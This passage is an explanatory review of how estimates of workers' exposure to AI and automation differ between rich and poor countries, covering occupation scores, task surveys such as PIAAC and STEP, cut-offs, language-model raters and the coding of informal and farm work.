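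An occupation with a score of 0 adds nothing to the national estimate, however many people work in it. Most Ethiopians farm, so a national figure of 10% or less is possible only if nearly all farmers count as unexposed. Frey and Osborne estimated a 0.87 probability of automation for American crop labourers. With that score, farmers who made up 60% of a workforce would add 52 percentage points to the national estimate. Changing the score to 0 would remove those points, which is enough to move a farming country from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

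The occupations that count as exposed to automation are mostly office jobs. Clerical workers are the most heavily represented in gradients 3 and 4, followed by professionals. The ILO also found rising exposure in media, software and finance jobs. Poor countries have few of these workers because they have fewer banks, insurers, large companies and public offices to employ them.

Augmentation is more evenly spread because it includes some jobs that are common everywhere. Shop sales assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau. Gmyrek and his co-authors count them as exposed because AI could help with customer service, stock control and sales analysis. In poorer countries, drivers are also a large part of the group AI could help. Lack of internet access lowers estimates of how many workers AI could help in practice, most of all in poor countries.

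About 32.5% of college graduates in low-income countries have exposed jobs, compared with 37.7% in high-income countries. This gap is much smaller than the gap between the two workforces as a whole, so most of the national difference reflects how few people in poor countries have graduate jobs. But the method makes similar exposure among graduates more likely, because it gives an accountant in Bamako the same score as an accountant in Paris.

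Exposed jobs can matter a great deal to a poor country even when they are a small share of employment, because office jobs make up a disproportionate share of its skilled, better-paid work. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many people a route into secure employment and helped women enter the workforce. Gmyrek and his co-authors worry that AI could close this route in developing countries before many people can take it.

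### Why the new ranking reverses the old one

Newer indices give high exposure scores to different occupations than Frey and Osborne's index does. The difference is visible within the United States, where Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared several sets of scores with occupations' median wages.

| Index | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 |
| ILO, 2023 version | 0.28 |
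| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.54 |

Frey and Osborne's probabilities fall as pay rises, while the language-model scores tend to rise with it. Countries with many low-paid workers therefore tend to rank as more exposed on the older scores than on the newer ones. Neither set of scores contains information about how Ethiopians farm or what Ethiopian clerks do at work.

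The newer indices also agree with one another fairly well. In the World Bank's comparison, the 2025 ILO–NASK scores correlate at 0.78 with Felten's language-model scores and at about 0.84 with the two versions from Eloundou and colleagues. The ranking of countries is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one team's method. The agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because all the teams assessed similar technology and relied on similar kinds of judgement. The same mistaken assumptions about what a job involves could affect both human and model ratings.

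Some of the reversal reflects a real difference between technologies. A language model can draft a letter but can't weed a field, so a farmer's low score is a reasonable measure of her exposure to a chatbot. It doesn't show that she is safe from tractors, or from robots that use AI to handle irregular objects. The World Bank considers whether AI will spread to manual tasks one of the main uncertainties of the next decade. If it did, many workers now scored as unexposed would need new scores, and the largest changes could come in the countries now ranked least exposed.

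The remaining weakness is that each occupation gets the same score worldwide. Cazzaniga and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that tasks can vary considerably between countries. Poland's task list gives the ILO an alternative to American descriptions, but Poland is also a high-income country. The Polish description of an office clerk may include a good deal of computer work that a clerk in a small Malian town never does.

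Correcting for differences in the work people do within the same occupation would probably widen the exposure gap between rich and poor countries. Gmyrek and his co-authors found that workers in developing countries do much less analytical work than people with the same job titles in richer ones, and concluded that the standard scores overstate their exposure. The economist Piotr Lewandowski and others also estimate that workers in low-income countries are about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income countries, largely because of these differences within occupations.

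## What changes when workers report their own tasks?

Two international surveys ask people what they do at work. The OECD runs the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), mostly in richer countries. The World Bank ran the Skills Toward Employment and Productivity survey (STEP) in urban areas of poorer ones. Both ask whether, or how often, a worker reads manuals, fills in forms, calculates prices, supervises others or uses a computer.

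When workers report their own tasks, researchers can give two people with the same job title different scores, and don't have to assume that an accountant in Bamako works like one in Paris. In rich countries, using these reports cut estimates of automation risk by about four-fifths. In poorer countries, the effect depends on which technology the researchers are assessing.

### How 47% became 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept Frey and Osborne's probabilities but linked them to people's tasks instead of their job titles. The PIAAC survey sorted American workers into only about 40 broad occupational groups, so a respondent could belong to any of several of Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations. Arntz and colleagues first assigned each respondent every probability in their group. They then estimated an equation that predicted the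 probability from the respondent's answers about tasks and their education, skills, pay, industry and employer size. If the equation predicted 0.4 for someone whose possible probabilities were 0.3 and 0.9, they gave more weight to 0.3. They then estimated the equation again with the new weights, and repeated this until the weights settled.

In the final equation, people who cooperated with colleagues or spent time influencing others had lower probabilities of automation, while those who sold things, exchanged information or worked with their fingers and hands had higher ones. The researchers applied the equation to workers in 21 OECD countries and counted those with a probability of 70% or more, much as Frey and Osborne had done. On average, 9% of workers met that threshold, ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. The share in the United States was also 9%, compared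 with Frey and Osborne's 47%. For Germany, Brzeski and Burk had earlier estimated 59% by applying Frey and Osborne's American probabilities to job titles.

Arntz and colleagues attribute the drop to the mix of tasks within each occupation. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks and retail salespeople a probability of automation above 90%, but in another American survey only 24% of the clerks and 4% of the salespeople did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact.

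Part of the drop from 47% to 9% probably comes from the statistical method. Suppose that Frey and Osborne's method gives five workers a probability of 0.9 and another five 0.1. The mean is 0.5, and half of the workers are above the cut-off. An equation that predicts these values imperfectly might give the first five workers 0.65 and the others 0.35. The mean is still 0.5, but nobody is above the cut-off. Frey and Osborne had placed most American jobs near one extreme or the other, and both clusters likewise moved towards the middle in the new estimates. Some of that movement reflects real differences between workers, but any imperfect equation would produce some of it too. The drop therefore probably exaggerates how much the estimated risk of the average job fell.

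The equation behind the 9% was fitted to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so the task-based estimate isn't an independent check on their view of what machines could do either. If they misjudged it, the estimate contains the same mistake.

In 2018, the OECD researchers Nedelkoska and Quintini repeated the exercise for 32 countries, using more detailed occupation codes and survey questions closer to the obstacles that Frey and Osborne had named. They estimated that 14% of jobs had at least a 70% chance of automation and that another 32% were quite vulnerable, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018). IZA World of Labor's headline, *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), fits the 14% figure, but adding the second group gives 46%, so how reassuring the estimates are depends heavily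 on the cut-off.

### Rebuilding an AI index from survey answers

These studies covered few poor countries. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) extended the approach to 108 countries. It also replaced Frey and Osborne's probabilities with the original version of Felten's AI index, which scores occupations based on the abilities they require.

They began with Americans, for whom they had both O*NET's ability ratings and PIAAC's survey answers. For each of 35 abilities, they estimated how its rating in a person's occupation varied with that person's answers to between three and eight questions. They could then score anyone who had answered the same questions, in any country:

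$$\text{Exposure}_i = \frac{1}{Y}\sum_{j=1}^{35} A_j \sum_n \hat{\beta}_{jn} Q_{in}$$

Here $Q_{in}$ is worker $i$'s answer to question $n$, $\hat{\beta}_{jn}$ is the link between that answer and ability $j$ in the United States, $A_j$ is the ability's exposure to AI, and $Y$ is the number of relevant abilities in the worker's occupation. Across broad American occupations, the new scores correlate with Felten's at 0.91, so the survey questions can substitute for O*NET's ratings fairly well, at least in the United States.

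When each occupation was given the same score everywhere, the least developed countries in the sample averaged about 0.5 US standard deviations below the United States. When scores came from workers' own answers, the gap grew to 0.8. If American scores followed a bell curve, the average worker in these countries would rank at about the 31st percentile of American workers on the first measure and the 21st on the second.

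The exposure score $x_o$ now depends on the country as well as the occupation. The gap between country $c$ and the United States then has three parts:

$$E_c - E_{US} = \sum_o \Delta s_o \, x_{o,US} + \sum_o s_{o,US} \, \Delta x_o + \sum_o \Delta s_o \, \Delta x_o$$

The symbol $\Delta$ means the country's value minus the American value. The first sum covers differences in which jobs people hold, the second covers differences in what they do in those jobs, and the third covers the interaction between the two.

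| Occupation | US share | US score | Poorer country's share | Poorer country's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 40% | 0.8 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Shop workers | 60% | 0.3 | 90% | 0.2 |
| Mean score | | 0.50 | | 0.23 |

The gap between the two countries' scores is −0.27. Differences in the jobs people hold account for −0.15, and differences in the tasks they do within those jobs account for −0.18. The interaction between the two reduces the gap by 0.06, because professionals' scores differ most between the countries and the poorer country has few professionals.

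*Workers' Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2026) attributes 78% of the variation in exposure across the surveyed countries to tasks within occupations and 31% to the mix of occupations, with an interaction of −9%. The exact split is uncertain, because an earlier version, *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025), attributed only about 47% to tasks. In both versions, accounting for tasks widened the gap between rich and poor countries. The 2026 version also gives the gap of 0.8.

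Exposure scores differed most between countries for managers, professionals and technicians. Clerks had the highest exposure at every income level, while the scores of cleaners, labourers and others in elementary occupations did not vary consistently with income. The correction therefore matters most for well-paid office workers, who are a small part of a poor country's workforce.

Computer use had the strongest influence. The share of workers using computers in each industry accounted for 24% to 45% of the variation between countries, depending on how the researchers measured a country's development. Education and literacy together accounted for about 17%.

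Only 53 of the 108 countries had survey data. For the other 55, including India, Bangladesh and Pakistan, the researchers predicted each occupation's score from national figures such as income per person, urbanisation and internet use. India's score is therefore an estimate of what its workers would report if they resembled workers in surveyed countries with similar characteristics. The researchers did not extend these predictions to countries poorer than Kenya, the poorest surveyed. Ethiopia and Mali are not among the 108. The study's "low-income" group also includes lower-middle-income countries such as Vietnam and the Philippines.

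### The ILO and World Bank adjustment

Gmyrek and colleagues made a similar correction to the ILO–NASK index of exposure to generative AI, using 31 countries from PIAAC and 15 from STEP. They measured four features of each occupation in each country:

- computer use
- routine manual work, such as long periods of physical labour
- non-routine analytical work, such as reading reports and solving problems
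- non-routine interpersonal work, such as negotiating and advising

Next, they estimated how the index score varied with these four measures across all 46 countries. They replaced each occupation's standard score with a score predicted from its local tasks, then averaged the results for each country. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. Exposure also followed national income more closely than it had with the standard scores.

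This adjustment changes countries' mean scores but doesn't give a new share of exposed jobs. Sorting occupations into the index's four gradients also requires knowing how exposure varies between the tasks in each occupation, and the researchers left that to more detailed national studies. The World Bank's 4.5% is the share of jobs in the two highest gradients, so it has no task-adjusted equivalent.

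It's also unclear whether doing less analytical work always makes a job safer from generative AI. In the seven countries with the most detailed data, analytical work was most common in the middle gradients. The highest gradient was mostly clerical and other highly digitised jobs, in which people often follow set procedures. A clerk in a poor country who does less analysis than a Belgian one may have less to gain from an AI assistant, but she could still be easy to replace. So the adjustment may be a better guide to augmentation than to automation.

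### Why the same correction moves two estimates apart

People in poorer countries tend to do more routine work and less analytical and interpersonal work than people with the same job titles in richer countries, according to *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum* (Caunedo, Keller and Shin, 2023). *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019) links routine work to low computer use, less education and weaker literacy.

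These differences generally raise the estimated risk on measures that follow Frey and Osborne. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Future of Work in Developing Economies*, Egaña del Sol and Joyce combined Frey and Osborne's probabilities with the tasks that more than 13,000 STEP respondents in ten countries reported. The share of jobs susceptible to automation ranged from 11% in Armenia to 42% in Ghana. The same kind of information moved Ghana down on the generative AI measure.

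| Source | Workers covered | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues | 21 OECD countries | Jobs at high risk of automation | 9% |
| Business Council of British Columbia | 32 OECD countries | Jobs at high risk of automation | 14% |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | Towns in 10 developing countries | Jobs susceptible to automation | 11% to 42% |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | 53 surveyed countries | Mean exposure to AI | Gap between the poorest countries and the US grows from 0.5 to 0.8 |
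| Gmyrek and colleagues | 46 countries | Mean exposure to generative AI | Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall |

A clerk in Accra might spend her day stamping forms, carrying files and copying figures into a ledger, while a clerk in Warsaw drafts emails and checks spreadsheets. The Accra clerk's repetitive manual work raises her exposure score if researchers are assessing robots and older office software, but lowers it if they are assessing chatbots, which can't do physical tasks like carrying files.

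The comparison shows where Ghana stands relative to richer countries, but not whether asking Ghanaians about their tasks raised Ghana's own estimate. In OECD countries, switching from job titles to tasks sharply lowered the estimated overall risk, and it may have done so in Ghana too. Even so, Ghana's 42% is more than four times the OECD average from 2016.

### How good are the survey answers?

PIAAC interviews a nationally representative sample of adults, but STEP covers only urban areas. STEP interviews took place in three waves, in 2012, 2013 and 2015–16, whereas the latest PIAAC interviews date from 2022–23. Gmyrek and colleagues used the most recent round for each PIAAC country and acknowledge that some of the difference between rich and poor countries reflects timing.

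The difference in survey dates could matter quite a lot. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two rounds of PIAAC in 13 high-income countries, about a decade apart in most of them. Exposure rose in every country except Hungary, mainly because people's tasks changed within their occupations. If tasks in Ghana and Vietnam have changed in a similar way, comparing their workers of 2012 or 2013 with Japanese workers of 2022 or 2023 overstates the gap in exposure. Newer survey answers would still not show what AI will do to these jobs. ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI*, a brief on measurement methods, notes that every exposure measure assumes today's task descriptions will stay meaningful, although past technologies often changed how work was organised.

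The two questionnaires also differ. PIAAC usually offers five answers, from "never" to "every day", while most STEP questions allow only yes or no. A person who sends one email a month can look the same in STEP as a person who sends fifty a day. Lewandowski and colleagues tested the effect by recalculating exposure with only the questions and answers available in STEP. The rank correlation between the original and recalculated country averages was 0.69, so the simpler questionnaire alone noticeably changes how countries rank.

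The worst problem is with STEP's reading questions, where 38% of answers are missing on average, compared with less than 1% in PIAAC. Caunedo and colleagues give rates of 63% for Ghana and 56% for Sri Lanka, two of the countries that Gmyrek and colleagues single out for their fall in the ranking. STEP first asks whether people read anything at work, so some of the missing answers may come from people who said no and skipped the rest. If so, the remaining answers would make the workforce appear to read more than it does.

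Caunedo and colleagues worked around the gaps with questions about computer use, which are identical in the two surveys and which nearly everyone answered. From PIAAC, they estimated a straight-line relationship between computer use and each of seven types of task:

$$\text{Task} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{Computer use}$$

They then used this relationship to predict how much of each task people in the STEP countries did, instead of relying on what those people had reported about their tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues followed the same procedure.

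Several checks support the predictions. The main results barely changed when Caunedo and colleagues allowed the relationship to vary between occupations, and then with national income. The predictions also correlated strongly with measures built from STEP's own task questions, except for manual work. This comparison is weakest for reading in Ghana and Sri Lanka, where more than half of the answers are missing.

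The procedure has a large effect on the ILO and World Bank adjustment. In the 15 STEP countries, the measures of manual, analytical and interpersonal work are all linear functions of computer use, so an occupation's adjusted score depends only on computer use, even though the method appears to combine four kinds of information. Ghana's fall in the ranking shows mainly that Ghanaians used computers at work less than people with similar jobs elsewhere. Computer use is relevant to generative AI, but it is a much narrower measure than a description of workers' tasks, and it may miss work that people now do on their phones.

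### What the corrections miss about traders and farmers

STEP samples adults in towns rather than the staff of registered firms, so it can include market traders, home-based tailors and other informal workers. But the harmonised data record little of what makes their work distinctive. PIAAC measures interpersonal work partly by asking how often people sell, persuade and negotiate, which a market trader may do all day. In the harmonised STEP data, the interpersonal score comes from computer use, so a trader who doesn't use a computer gets a low score however well she bargains.

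Lewandowski and colleagues used more of STEP's own task questions, but another gap affects the self-employed. PIAAC includes questions about how often people plan their activities and organise their time, and the researchers used one or both answers to estimate most of the 35 abilities. STEP has no equivalent questions, so it doesn't record the planning and organising that a woman who runs her own stall does every day.

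Their analysis of what drives exposure includes education, literacy, age, sex and industry, but neither self-employment nor informality, so it can't show whether an unregistered bookkeeper does different work from a registered one with the same education in the same industry. They also assume that the link between tasks and abilities among American workers holds elsewhere. Arntz and colleagues made a similar assumption when they gave workers with the same tasks the same risk in every country, which is easier to accept for Austria and Korea than for a Ghanaian workshop with unreliable electricity.

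The estimates include rural workers outside farming only indirectly. Lewandowski and colleagues reweighted the surveys to match each country's national mix of occupations. A village shopkeeper therefore counts in the total, but her score comes from shopkeepers in town, who may have more customers, more paperwork and better internet access.

Farmers are missing from these estimates. Because STEP has no rural sample, Lewandowski and colleagues dropped skilled farm workers from every country, including rich ones where PIAAC had interviewed them. Gmyrek and colleagues did the same, and Caunedo and colleagues considered only workers outside agriculture. The widening of the gap from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore describes only the non-farm workforce. Lewandowski and colleagues' 108 countries have about 89% of the world's employment, but the surveys and predictions don't describe all of those workers.

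In a country where 60% of people farm, lowering the average score of everyone else by 0.1 reduces the national mean by only 0.04.

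## Which modelling choices produce the gaps?

An imaginary economy has 100 workers: 60 small farmers, 15 market traders, 8 builders or craft workers, 5 drivers, 5 teachers or nurses, 4 other manual workers and 3 clerks. Depending on the method, published scores put automation exposure for this same workforce anywhere from 3% to 82%. Changing one modelling choice at a time shows where the difference comes from.

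Each group needs a detailed occupation, so this example assumes that the builders and craft workers are carpenters, the drivers are taxi drivers, the teachers and nurses are all primary school teachers, the other manual workers are cleaners, and the clerks are accounting clerks. The older scores are Frey and Osborne's probabilities for the closest American occupations. The newer scores come from the ILO–NASK index of generative AI exposure, for which Gmyrek and colleagues published each occupation's mean score, standard deviation and category.

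| Workers | Number | Frey and Osborne | ILO–NASK mean | ILO–NASK category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small farmers | 60 | 0.87 as labourers, 0.047 as farm owners | 0.13 | Not exposed |
| Market traders | 15 | 0.94 | 0.35 | Gradient 1 |
| Carpenters | 8 | 0.72 | 0.13 | Not exposed |
| Taxi drivers | 5 | 0.89 | 0.28 | Gradient 1 |
| Primary school teachers | 5 | 0.004 | 0.26 | Not exposed |
| Cleaners | 4 | 0.69 | 0.14 | Not exposed |
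| Bookkeeping clerks | 3 | 0.98 | 0.64 | Gradient 4 |

Weighting each score by the number of workers gives an average for the economy. With farmers classed as labourers, Frey and Osborne's average is 0.82, close to the World Bank's 85% for Ethiopia. The ILO–NASK average is 0.19. The share of workers in any of the four exposed gradients is 23%, and the share in the top two, which the Bank counted in 2026, is 3%.

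| Change | Before | After | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's farmers become owners instead of labourers | 82 | 33 | Occupational code |
| ILO–NASK scores replace Frey and Osborne's, with farmers still labourers | 82 | 17 | Technology and scale |
| ILO–NASK's farmers become subsistence farmers instead of labourers | 17 | 19 | Occupational code |
| A count of workers with any exposure replaces the average | 19 | 23 | Averaging or counting |
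| The count drops to the top two gradients | 23 | 3 | Cut-off |

### The technology and the farmers' code

The largest drop, from 82 to 17, comes from measuring exposure to generative AI instead of machines in general. But its size depends on how the researchers code farmers. If both indices treat them as owners or managers, the figure falls only from 33 to 28, because Frey and Osborne gave American farm owners a very low probability of automation and the estimate is therefore already low before the technology changes.

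Recoding labourers as owners lowers the national figure by 49 points under Frey and Osborne's scores, because the classifier treated management as hard to automate. The same change raises the figure by 11 points under the ILO–NASK scores, because farm managers, unlike labourers, do paperwork that a chatbot could help with. Since the effect of coding depends on the scores used, the gap can't be divided into fixed shares for technology and coding. The World Bank appears to have given farmers a high score in 2016, so the 65-point drop is probably the better guide to what happened between 2016 and 2026.

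Some of that drop also comes from a difference in what the two numbers measure, rather than in technology, although both scales run from 0 to 1. Frey and Osborne's 0.87 is a probability that machines could take over an occupation. The ILO–NASK 0.09 for crop labourers is an average rating of how far generative AI could automate each of their tasks. A job in which AI could do half of every task would score 0.5 on the ILO–NASK scale, but would be labelled 0 under a strict reading of Frey and Osborne's test, which was whether machines could do all the tasks.

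An AI index can cover physical abilities and still rank office work highest, so adding them is not enough to restore the 2016 ranking. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI systems with occupational requirements in nine cognitive, social and physical domains, and finds current AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work.

### Averaging and counting

In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used the ILO–NASK index to calculate mean exposure scores for 141 countries. Burundi had the lowest score, 0.144, and Luxembourg the highest, 0.37. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers accounted for 69.3% of Burundi's score.

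The ILO–NASK index classifies all of these occupations as not exposed, yet they contribute about 0.100 of Burundi's average score of 0.144. Their scores are only 0.12 or 0.13, so a contribution that large implies that they employ roughly 80% of the workforce. A count of exposed jobs would exclude all of these workers. Only 3.1% of Burundi's workers have white-collar jobs, so reading 0.144 as "14% of jobs" would badly misrepresent the country.

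The same thing happens in the 100-worker economy. The farmers, carpenters, teachers and cleaners are all classed as "not exposed", yet they account for more than half of the mean score. The three bookkeepers account for a tenth of it, but they are the only workers counted in the top two gradients.

No occupation in the ILO–NASK index scores zero. The lowest score, 0.09, goes to crop labourers, bricklayers, and people who collect water and firewood, among others, so no country's mean exposure can fall below 0.09. AI might help slightly with such work, but the score may also reflect raters avoiding the ends of a sliding scale. This floor makes countries look more alike. Luxembourg's mean is 2.6 times Burundi's, but if 0.09 amounts to no exposure in practice, subtracting it from both countries' means raises the ratio to about 5.

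Counting workers above a threshold, instead of averaging their scores, pushes national figures towards the extremes. In the 100-worker economy, the average Frey and Osborne score is 82% when farmers are classed as labourers, but 91% of workers score above their 0.7 cut-off. Only the teachers and cleaners score below it, the cleaners by only 0.01. On the ILO–NASK scores, the average is 19%, but only 3% of workers are in the top two gradients.

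| Comparison | Older scores | Newer scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with average | 82 | 19 | 4 |
| Count with count | 91 | 3 | 30 |
| Average with count | 82 | 3 | 27 |

The World Bank's two headline figures are an example of the mixed kind in the last row, since the two-thirds published in 2016 is an average and the 4.5% published in 2026 is a count. They therefore differ in the statistic used as well as the technology covered. If the Bank had published averages both times, the ranking would still have reversed, but the fall would have looked much smaller.

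Averages can also misrepresent a country's mix of jobs when the employment data are coarse. Murugan and colleagues had employment figures for only 40 broad groups, so they gave each group the unweighted average of its detailed occupations' scores. Sales workers include contact centre salespeople, who score 0.61, and street food sellers, who score 0.22. Both count equally towards the group average of about 0.36, even in a country with thousands of street food sellers and no contact centres. Murugan and colleagues acknowledge this loss of detail and give the example of group 26, which combines lawyers with musicians.

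Weighting exposure by the number of workers rather than by their pay is also a modelling choice. In India, managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 14% of employment but earn 30.4% of the wage bill, according to the same study. In the United States, they make up 61% of employment and earn 74.2% of the wage bill. The American share is more than four times the Indian one by headcount but less than two and a half times by pay, so an estimate of how much income is exposed would show a smaller gap between the two countries than an estimate of how many people are.

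### Where the cut-off falls

Lowering the cut-off to include all four gradients instead of the top two raises the figure for the 100-worker economy from 3% to 23%. The 20 extra workers are the market traders and taxi drivers, who only just qualify.

In the ILO–NASK annex, an occupation counts as exposed when the mean and standard deviation of its task ratings add up to at least 0.5. Market traders reach 0.52 and taxi drivers 0.51. Telecommunications engineering technicians have a much higher mean, 0.45, but reach only 0.49 and count as minimally exposed. It makes sense to include jobs where AI could do some tasks well even if it can't do most of them, but the rule puts a fifth of this workforce within 0.02 of the threshold. Slightly lower ratings would cut the exposure estimate from 23% to 3%, with no change in the work itself.

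The national figure also depends on how traders are coded. If a statistician working from an interviewer's notes records them as street vendors instead of stall and market salespersons, their score is 0.20, they count as not exposed, and that figure drops to 8%. If the drivers are also recorded as carrying passengers on motorcycles instead of in cars, their exposure is minimal and the figure drops to 3%. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that 11% of jobs in low-income countries have some exposure, which is within the range these two coding decisions produce.

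None of this affects the top-two figure, because traders and drivers score far below its cut-off, but that figure does depend on what kind of clerks the country has. Stock clerks score 0.37 and have minimal exposure, so the estimate would be zero if the three clerks worked in a warehouse instead of an accounts office.

The choice of threshold also changes estimates for rich countries. In the best-known US estimate, Eloundou and colleagues used the same scores to report that 80% of workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models, and that 19% could have at least half affected. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how later studies kept using those 2023 scores, often without mentioning their limitations. The threshold can matter more in a farming economy, where a few large occupational groups can move the total by tens of percentage points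 when their scores cross it. In a more varied economy, workers are spread over many occupations, so small errors on either side of the threshold are more likely to cancel out.

### Who rates the tasks, and when

Many exposure scores now come from language models, and the scores depend on which model researchers use. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet what percentage of each task in the American O*NET database AI could perform. Each model had to reason through the task, give a percentage and state its confidence in the answer. Dominski and Lee repeated this for five stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to agents that carry out whole workflows.

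Claude and ChatGPT both produced the rise for customer service representatives, from about 50% to about 80% in roughly two years, but they agreed less well on other jobs. Hurulle and Ekanayake point out that interior designers are among the 40 occupations with the largest increases up to late 2023 in Claude's estimates, but not in ChatGPT's. Claude's increases were also generally slightly larger.

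For the customer service figures, the same models assessed every stage from a written description of its abilities, not from a record of what such software did in each year.

In a 2026 revision, Dominski, Lee and a co-author used three newer models, split each task into subtasks and reduced the stages to four. Mean exposure across American occupations rose from about 12 out of 100 before chatbots to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. The share of tasks scoring 50 or more rose from 8% with chatbots to 41% with agents. Exposure rose by 64.7 points for computer programmers but by only 9.5 for roofers and 9.0 for dishwashers.

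Because of this unevenness, updating an index to newer AI can widen the measured gap between rich and poor countries even when neither workforce has changed. A group of American office support workers gained 58.5 points over the same stages. If the three clerks in the 100-worker economy gained as much, the national mean would rise by less than 2 points. In a country with 20 clerks per 100 workers, the same gain would raise the mean by nearly 12 points.

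A newer index doesn't always give a higher figure, because researchers tend to change the method too. The ILO's 2025 estimate of global exposure is lower overall than its 2023 estimate, despite two years of progress in AI. But the share of women's jobs in high-income countries in the highest exposure category rose from 7.8% to 9.6%. The ILO also changed who scored the tasks and how, so the difference between the two editions reflects both better technology and new scoring.

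Other comparisons hold the instructions fixed and vary only the model. Lund and colleagues describe work by Yin and others, who gave Eloundou's scoring rules to three newer models and found that mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models agreed fairly well about purely physical and purely linguistic work, but disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that combine thinking with physical tasks. Market trading and farming for sale both combine the two. A trader, for example, bargains, tracks debts, and carries and arranges her stock. If this pattern holds for such work, the ratings are least stable for some of the largest occupations in poor countries.

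Raters sometimes agree more closely. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three models score 17,951 pairs of occupations and tasks. The models' average occupation scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. All three models gave a zero to about 43% of tasks, probably because the scoring rules first screened out physical work. Clear rules like these seem to reduce disagreement, although all three models can still make the same mistake.

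New grading instructions can reclassify thousands of tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compared a new grading of American tasks with an existing benchmark. The new grading moved 3,149 tasks from "exposed with extra software" to "not exposed", including a lawyer's presentation of a case to a jury and an architect's visits to a building site. Another 535 went from directly exposed to not exposed. Many of these tasks involve words that somebody has to say in person. Much of an informal worker's contact with customers also requires being there, so a grader who considers only the words would overstate how much of it AI could do.

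### Agreement on rank and agreement on level

The World Bank compared six sets of AI exposure scores from three research teams and found most of them highly correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.55 to 0.91. The highest correlation is between the ILO's 2023 and 2025 indices, which have a common origin. The lowest is between the ILO's 2023 index and a version of Felten's index for image recognition, which measure exposure to different technologies.

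*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) came to almost the opposite conclusion, that scores from different studies are not strongly correlated. Lund and colleagues add that some pairs are negatively correlated. This comparison covers a wider range of measures, including Frey and Osborne's probabilities and an index of which tasks suit machine learning. In its brief on measurement, the ILO also concludes that the available indices vary widely with the method. These findings are compatible because indices of generative AI tend to agree with one another, while indices from different technological periods often don't. The World Bank's comparison leaves out Frey and Osborne, so it can't explain the gap between the Bank's own figures for 2016 and 2026.

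Even recent indices agree on less than their overall correlations suggest. The scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* correlate at about 0.92 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43 among the tasks left after screening out physical work. Some of this drop is automatic because the comparison covers a narrower range of tasks. Its size, however, suggests that the two indices agree mainly that AI can't do physical work, and much less about which of the remaining tasks it can do.

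The choice of index barely changes how countries rank. When Murugan and colleagues recalculated their national scores with two other indices, the rank correlations with the original were 0.993 and 0.990. The share of workers in white-collar jobs alone explains 91% of the variation in their national scores, so any index that rates office work as more exposed than field work will put countries in almost the same order. The ranking contains little information beyond that share.

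A correlation also doesn't measure the level of the scores. If a more generous rater added 0.2 to every ILO–NASK score in the 100-worker economy, the new scores would correlate perfectly with the old ones. But the mean would rise from 0.19 to 0.39, and the share of workers scoring above 0.5 would rise from 3% to 18% because the traders would pass that threshold.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found a larger effect with real data. They gave nine language models identical instructions to rate the same 1,100 combinations of tasks and occupations, then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was. The models ranked jobs similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model. Asking the same model again made little difference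 to the ranking. Switching to another version from the same company could change the ratings as much as switching to a different company's model.

Henseke and colleagues responded by using each job's percentile rank instead of its score. Ranks work well for testing whether more exposed workers have lost pay relative to others, but they can't be used to count exposed jobs, because half of all jobs are above the median by definition. Headline figures such as 4.5% depend on the level of the scores, which is what the raters disagree about most. The ILO's survey of workers and its expert reviews give its scores a firmer basis than a single model's ratings, but the threshold for "exposed" is still a convention.

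The ranking's own weak point is the employment data. In Murugan and colleagues' results, Niger scores 0.241 and Somalia 0.259, both above India's 0.217, although both countries are far poorer. Every country gets the same occupation scores, so the difference has to come from the recorded mix of jobs. A survey that leaves out farmers who grow food mainly for their own households would make a poor country look considerably more exposed to AI.

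## How do labour surveys record informal workers?

Labour force surveys sort complicated working lives into a few categories. In a typical week, a woman might spend 25 hours growing maize and beans, mostly for her own household, 12 hours reselling soap and cooking oil from a market stall, and 8 hours sewing clothes for neighbours. An exposure estimate usually treats her as one worker in one occupation. The survey's rules determine which occupation that is and whether she counts as employed at all.

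### One week, one main job, one code

Interviewers usually ask what a person did in a short reference period, often the previous seven days. Under the international standards, anyone who worked at least one hour for pay or profit in that period counts as employed. If a person has several jobs, the main job is normally the one with the longest usual hours, and statisticians give it an occupation code. Many surveys also ask about a second job, but the standard exposure formula uses only one occupation per worker.

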